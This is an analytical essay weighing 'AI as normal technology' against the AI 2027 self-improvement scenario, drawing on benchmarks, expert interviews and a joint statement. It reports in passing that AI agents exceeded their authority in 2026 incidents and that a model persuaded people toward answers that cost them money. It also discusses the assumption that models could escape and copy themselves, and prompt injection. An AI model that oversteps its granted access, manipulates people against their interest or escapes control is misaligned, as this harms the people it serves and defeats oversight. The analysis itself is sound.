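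That goes a little too far. A capability has to exist before anyone can adopt it, so a forecast of when it will arrive gives the earliest date for its effects. If Hassabis is right, some effects that now seem remote could begin around 2029, and the institutional reforms that Narayanan and Kapoor want would have to start well before then.

They apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. In 2025 they put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind in models, and expected knowledge of how to build them to keep spreading because hundreds of thousands of people work in the field, too many to keep secrets. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months matters little compared with how well each country uses AI. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where such a lead could matter most.

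### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would be a turning point for safety. They think the fear that an AI above some level of ability could escape human control confuses capability with power. They use "capability" to mean the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is a property of the system. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on the access and authority that people give the system.

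Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who prefers that term to AGI. His list includes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and producing difficult software from scratch. It also includes things that people would have to permit, such as acting on the internet, giving directions to humans, ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the capabilities to keep growing, but say that people can withhold the permissions at any level of capability. They think businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, after the same claim.

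The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people will keep power from capable systems. In the Asterisk interview, Cotra asked Narayanan about a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because their competitors let AI make every decision and they would fall behind if they didn't do the same. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan replied, though he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, without which no company today could compete. In his 2026 keynote, he said a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned. The two statements are consistent only if human executives keep some real authority, and in Cotra's example they don't. Even if each firm freely chose to give its AI a little more power, the combined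 result could be one that nobody would have chosen.

Some capabilities are also ways of getting power. An AI that is good at breaking into computers or persuading people may gain access that nobody meant to give it. In a piece with Cotra, Narayanan said that safety should not rely on escape being difficult, and that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself. He would rather start by building defences in the outside world against weak models, then strengthen them as the models improve. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authority are evidence against assuming that people always grant access deliberately, although how much the incidents show is disputed, for example in Lehmann's (2026) interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

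### An AI that a firm could hire

Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electric motors, which slowed the adoption of electricity. An AI that could do any job a person can do from a computer might join a firm the way a remote bookkeeper does. The firm would set up an account and send some instructions, and the AI would ask questions and learn how the firm works, so most of the reorganisation would be unnecessary. This "drop-in" worker is the most serious difficulty for the claim that AGI is not a milestone, because reaching one particular level of capability would remove much of the delay.

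A fully general AI would also undermine what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs. They call humans "a moving target" because when AI automates a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. But a fully general AI could do the new tasks too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) turns this into a short proof. Suppose that AI can do everything better than a person, and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. Then AI takes all the existing jobs, and any new jobs that result, until none are left. People might still pay extra for things made by humans, but theahura thinks this demand would be about as important to the world economy as hand-carved souvenirs.

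The second premise is weaker than it looks. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, while computing power is scarce, it may pay to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This protects some jobs but not necessarily their wages, which could fall towards the cost of having AI do the same work. If that cost becomes very low, as theahura expects, having a job would be worth little.

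Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute that such a worker is close. In 2025 they were "extremely skeptical" that agents could replace workers without careful evaluation and integration. In his keynote, Narayanan reported that his group had tested models released by three leading companies over about two years, scoring reliability separately from accuracy. Reliability covered whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell if it has done the task correctly, and fails in ways that are recoverable. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

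Employers need an agent to be consistent as well as accurate. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, so a firm could give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 per cent of the time, so someone would have to check all its work. The usual benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties that a drop-in worker would need: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision.

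Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how long this will last. Cotra suspects that AI is unreliable because it lacks one or two abilities, mainly noticing and correcting its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If it reached human level at those, many of its failures could disappear together. Companies might achieve this by training AI on a huge variety of games and simulations, so that it needed perhaps 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million. Narayanan thinks a long period of improvement is most likely, but concedes it is "not logically required".

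In the keynote he also pointed to occupations that have outlasted predictions that they would disappear. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be all but extinct in five years, but their numbers have grown. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. These cases are good evidence against inferring mass unemployment from a test score. They are weaker evidence about a drop-in worker, because people in these occupations kept work thanks to tasks the software couldn't do, such as the parts of a radiologist's job other than reading scans.

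### Freelance projects and personal assistants

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring whether an AI can act as a drop-in worker. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often their work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

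That is a very large change in thirteen months, and it was in whole pieces of paid work, not exam questions. As a rough calculation, suppose a client tries the AI first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer for 1,000 dollars if it isn't good enough. Leaving aside the price of the AI, this saves money whenever checking costs less than the success rate times the freelancer's fee. She could spend up to 25 dollars on checking at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, and up to 413 dollars at 41.3 per cent. Work that is easy to check therefore becomes worth giving to the AI much earlier than work that takes an expert hours to check. There is no single score at which AI suddenly becomes useful, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but scores can evidently rise through the whole range quickly.

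The index leaves out much of what an employee does. Someone has usually decided what the client needs before a project reaches a freelancer, and someone else will have to deal with the result. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and being accountable for it. The index mainly tests building, which was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. It also measures what AI can do with projects, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers, and a success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent fails predictably.

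Cotra proposed a more everyday test in April 2025. She asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would "definitely be a big shift". Developers would have to overcome about half a dozen barriers to build it, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or an email hijacks the agent. If they overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how it had happened so fast. He would also have found a slow and expensive agent "super convincing" if it could reliably plan a wedding, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.

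Some people think a product of this kind has arrived. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler is 85 per cent sure that AI has met what he considers the best definition of AGI, a product that one can install and then treat like a knowledge worker. The product is Anthropic's Claude Tag, and he credits its integration into people's work, not a new model. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor were correct that products matter more than models, but wrong to expect the products to take so long to build. But his verdict is an enthusiast's first impression, and it concerns office work more than errands. Narayanan's rule of July 2026, that an agent can have only two of the three properties, implies that he had not yet seen an assistant he would trust to spend his money unsupervised. Better evidence would be a record of how often people let an assistant buy and send things without checking, and how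 often they regret it.

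## Whether self-improving AI would break the argument

Cautious hospitals, slow regulators and unreliable assistants all delay AI after it has left the laboratory, but the decisive events in the AI 2027 scenario happen before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who wrote the scenario, expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. If that works, a company could get from useful coding agents to superintelligence even if no hospital changed how it works.

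### From automated coding to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds its models mainly to do AI research. *AI 2027* tracks how much these models speed up algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of methods that get more capable AI out of the same computing power.

| Month in 2027 | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Algorithmic progress, relative to people working without AI |
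|---|---|---|
| January | Run experiments almost as well as the best human engineers | 3 times as fast |
| March | Write code better than any person, quickly and cheaply | 4 times |
| June | Do most of the research, with people giving high-level feedback | 10 times |
| September | Outdo every human AI researcher | 50 times |

Superintelligence follows in December. "AI 2027" does allow for bottlenecks. By March of that year, OpenBrain's AI workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet the pace of progress only quadruples, because research also requires "taste", the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Taste is harder to train than coding because feedback is slow and data are scarce. OpenBrain uses its plentiful AI coders to build training exercises in research, and by then its models can also judge work that no automatic test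 can score. The rest of the scenario depends on this step from coding to taste.

"AI 2027" dates each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to get there from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. A step that would take people ten years takes about ten weeks at fifty times the pace, so a modest error in the speed-up moves the dates a long way. The forecast says events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, and a July 2025 update pushed back its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half.

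Almost none of the limits on how fast AI is adopted apply inside OpenBrain. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander points out that AI companies are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and free to use a new model immediately. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't hurt a patient. The rest of the economy adopts AI later, when superintelligence can help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

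### Bottlenecks in research

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the loop would run so fast even inside a laboratory. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they noted that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander accepts that the increase would be gradual but doesn't find this reassuring, because an exponential curve has no jumps either and can still become very steep.

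Their later argument is better, because it says what would keep the curve from steepening. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can speed up a share p of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does half of the research work and makes that half a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI's share is 90 per cent, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99 per cent about fifty times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a substantial share to stay slow because of limited computing power, the need for data from real-world experiments, and bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because they aren't holding anything up. AI 2027 predicts that the slow share will keep shrinking as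 AI learns the remaining skills. Both sides could use the same formula, so settling the disagreement requires evidence about how much of the work AI can speed up.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, even if OpenBrain succeeded. A better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, such as the need for other people's data, money and permission.

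This reply fails if the AI can talk people into giving permission, or foresee events so well that nobody can compete without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's one really concrete prediction is about these two abilities. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think much of the error in both tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit.

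Alexander agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. The best forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, who beat them, and weighted averages of many forecasts and better software followed. Someone who declared a ceiling at any of these points would have been wrong. Alexander compares placing the limit at the human level to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. He concedes, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example, with perhaps little room for improvement.

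Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has misread their claim as one about biology. They count tools and training as part of human ability, so it rises as those improve. Better polling, for example, improves everybody's election forecasts. Their claim is about the benefit of more computation, which they say is enormous for a chess program searching more positions but small for election forecasting, where a trained team with simple tools can already get nearly everything out of the evidence. This makes the claim clearer but harder to test. If people may use better tools each year, including AI, the contest is partly AI against AI, and they don't say how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" better.

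In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI model was close behind superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The institute extrapolated that AI would draw level around the end of 2026. A tie would not contradict the prediction, and the questions cover more than geopolitics, but several generations of models have come out since the report.

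The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer their choices. Claude was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, because the human persuaders earned bonuses for success but had no special training, and losing a few dollars is a mild form of acting against one's interest. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was already more persuasive than motivated amateurs.

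### How their wording changed

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that they could not be certain of their predictions, though a month later they called treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In their September guide, they write that their thesis holds "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They add in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

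In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He also said he wasn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had listed measuring progress towards self-improvement as the first item on their new organisation's research agenda.

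Narayanan and Kapoor's position changed, though less than the new wording suggests. Their forecast and their reasons for it are the same. But in 2025 they expected the framework to survive a possibility that, by 2026, they had written into their thesis as a condition under which it might stop applying. Another weakness of the new wording is that it is nearly true by definition that the framework will hold until AI's effects become discontinuous. The framework helps a government or a firm only if somebody can see the discontinuity coming, and that requires a test of whether AI can do research.

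### An experiment with unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, tried to test AI agents on open-ended questions, where the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. Most tests of AI research instead set verifiable tasks, which a computer can score, such as making a small model train faster. The team took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent wrote its own paper on each question, and researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results.

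One question was whether researchers can separate a chatbot's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new cases, before anyone knows the right answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for computing, and full web access.

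On NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines, though nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their opening ideas even resembled those of the human authors. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failure to five weaknesses that showed up afterwards:

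- **Judgement.** The agents rested large conclusions on small, hand-picked or artificial data. After a few failed attempts at an alarm, one agent concluded that no alarm using the model's inner workings would beat existing methods, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".
- **Creative problem-solving.** When criticism came in, they added caveats and narrowed their claims, and rarely redesigned an experiment.
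- **Backtracking.** The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, and then never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents left over half of their model credit unspent.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers broke the page limit, and the personality agent explored for five hours after planning 42.

A repeat of the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of these failures. The new agent did find realistic data, but it made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full 3,000 dollars in just over two days.

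A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and caught many of the flaws that human experts later found, which fits AI 2027 better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, developers can use its verdicts as a training signal, which is roughly how OpenBrain teaches its models research taste. Kirgis and colleagues see this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

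Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and each had already answered the question in another way. The original authors had taken months, while the agents had only days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that their core team includes people known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The rejections don't look mistaken, since the papers were poor by any standard, but these limitations restrict how far they generalise.

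A bigger problem is that the team couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic had deliberately restricted it on frontier AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with more papers and newer models. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were still presenting the two rejections as their first results and promising to repeat the exercise.

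### Faster progress, and new proofs

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had written that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models than on anything it had observed in current ones.

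By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In May its founder, Demis Hassabis, had predicted "clear gains in terms of speed of your research", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which falls well short of AI improving itself without people.

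Amdahl's law gives a doubling if AI makes half of the work almost instantaneous and leaves the other half unchanged. AI 2027 has about the same speedup at the end of 2026, when the model built by its fictional company, OpenBrain, doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. METR's figure is broader, because it covers improvement from every source and not only from algorithms. Still, one real company seems to be roughly where the scenario put OpenBrain. The next year will be much more informative than the last, because the two views diverge from here.

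METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their November statement with Bommasani described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect rapid progress on well-specified tasks. But the research that produced this progress was real research at a company, with open-ended parts. Either AI helped with those parts too, or they matter less to the pace than Narayanan and Kapoor think. The two acknowledge that they don't know whether open-ended research is on the critical path to self-improvement.

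The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. It found no sign that AI mainly looks for counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones.

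Software can check every line of a proof, so these results are in the domain where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to succeed. But they undermine the explanation that AI succeeds there by raising a score in small steps. Proving a famous conjecture takes new ideas and a willingness to abandon dead ends, two of the things that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked. AI evidently can work creatively when it can tell whether it has succeeded. The remaining difficulty is choosing a question and knowing what evidence would settle it. That is narrower than "creativity and judgement", but AI research requires a lot of it.

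It is also hard to show that the chasm is growing, because that would take at least two measurements of open-ended work, some time apart, and the Kirgis study provides only one. But scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose steeply over the past year. Those projects come with a client's brief, so they are less open-ended than research, but like research, they are not scored by an automatic checker.

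### What the two sides agreed on

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they were preparing a joint statement with the AI 2027 authors. Asterisk published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, signed by Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop in July, participants had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and been surprised to find none.

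The statement's central term is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't think anyone will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their estimates when they published AI 2027.

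All five thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, and AI to remain unable to discover new science independently. The proofs of 2026 have made that last expectation look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science. Both camps underestimated AI here, so the truth need not lie between their views.

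They also agreed on a good deal of policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other ways of controlling it.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
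- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Their last point concerns self-improvement directly. They disagree about whether it would cause an explosion in capabilities, but they agree that a secret explosion would be dangerous and that information about the latest capabilities should flow quickly from the companies to the public. A year later, METR carried out the kind of outside assessment they had in mind. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.
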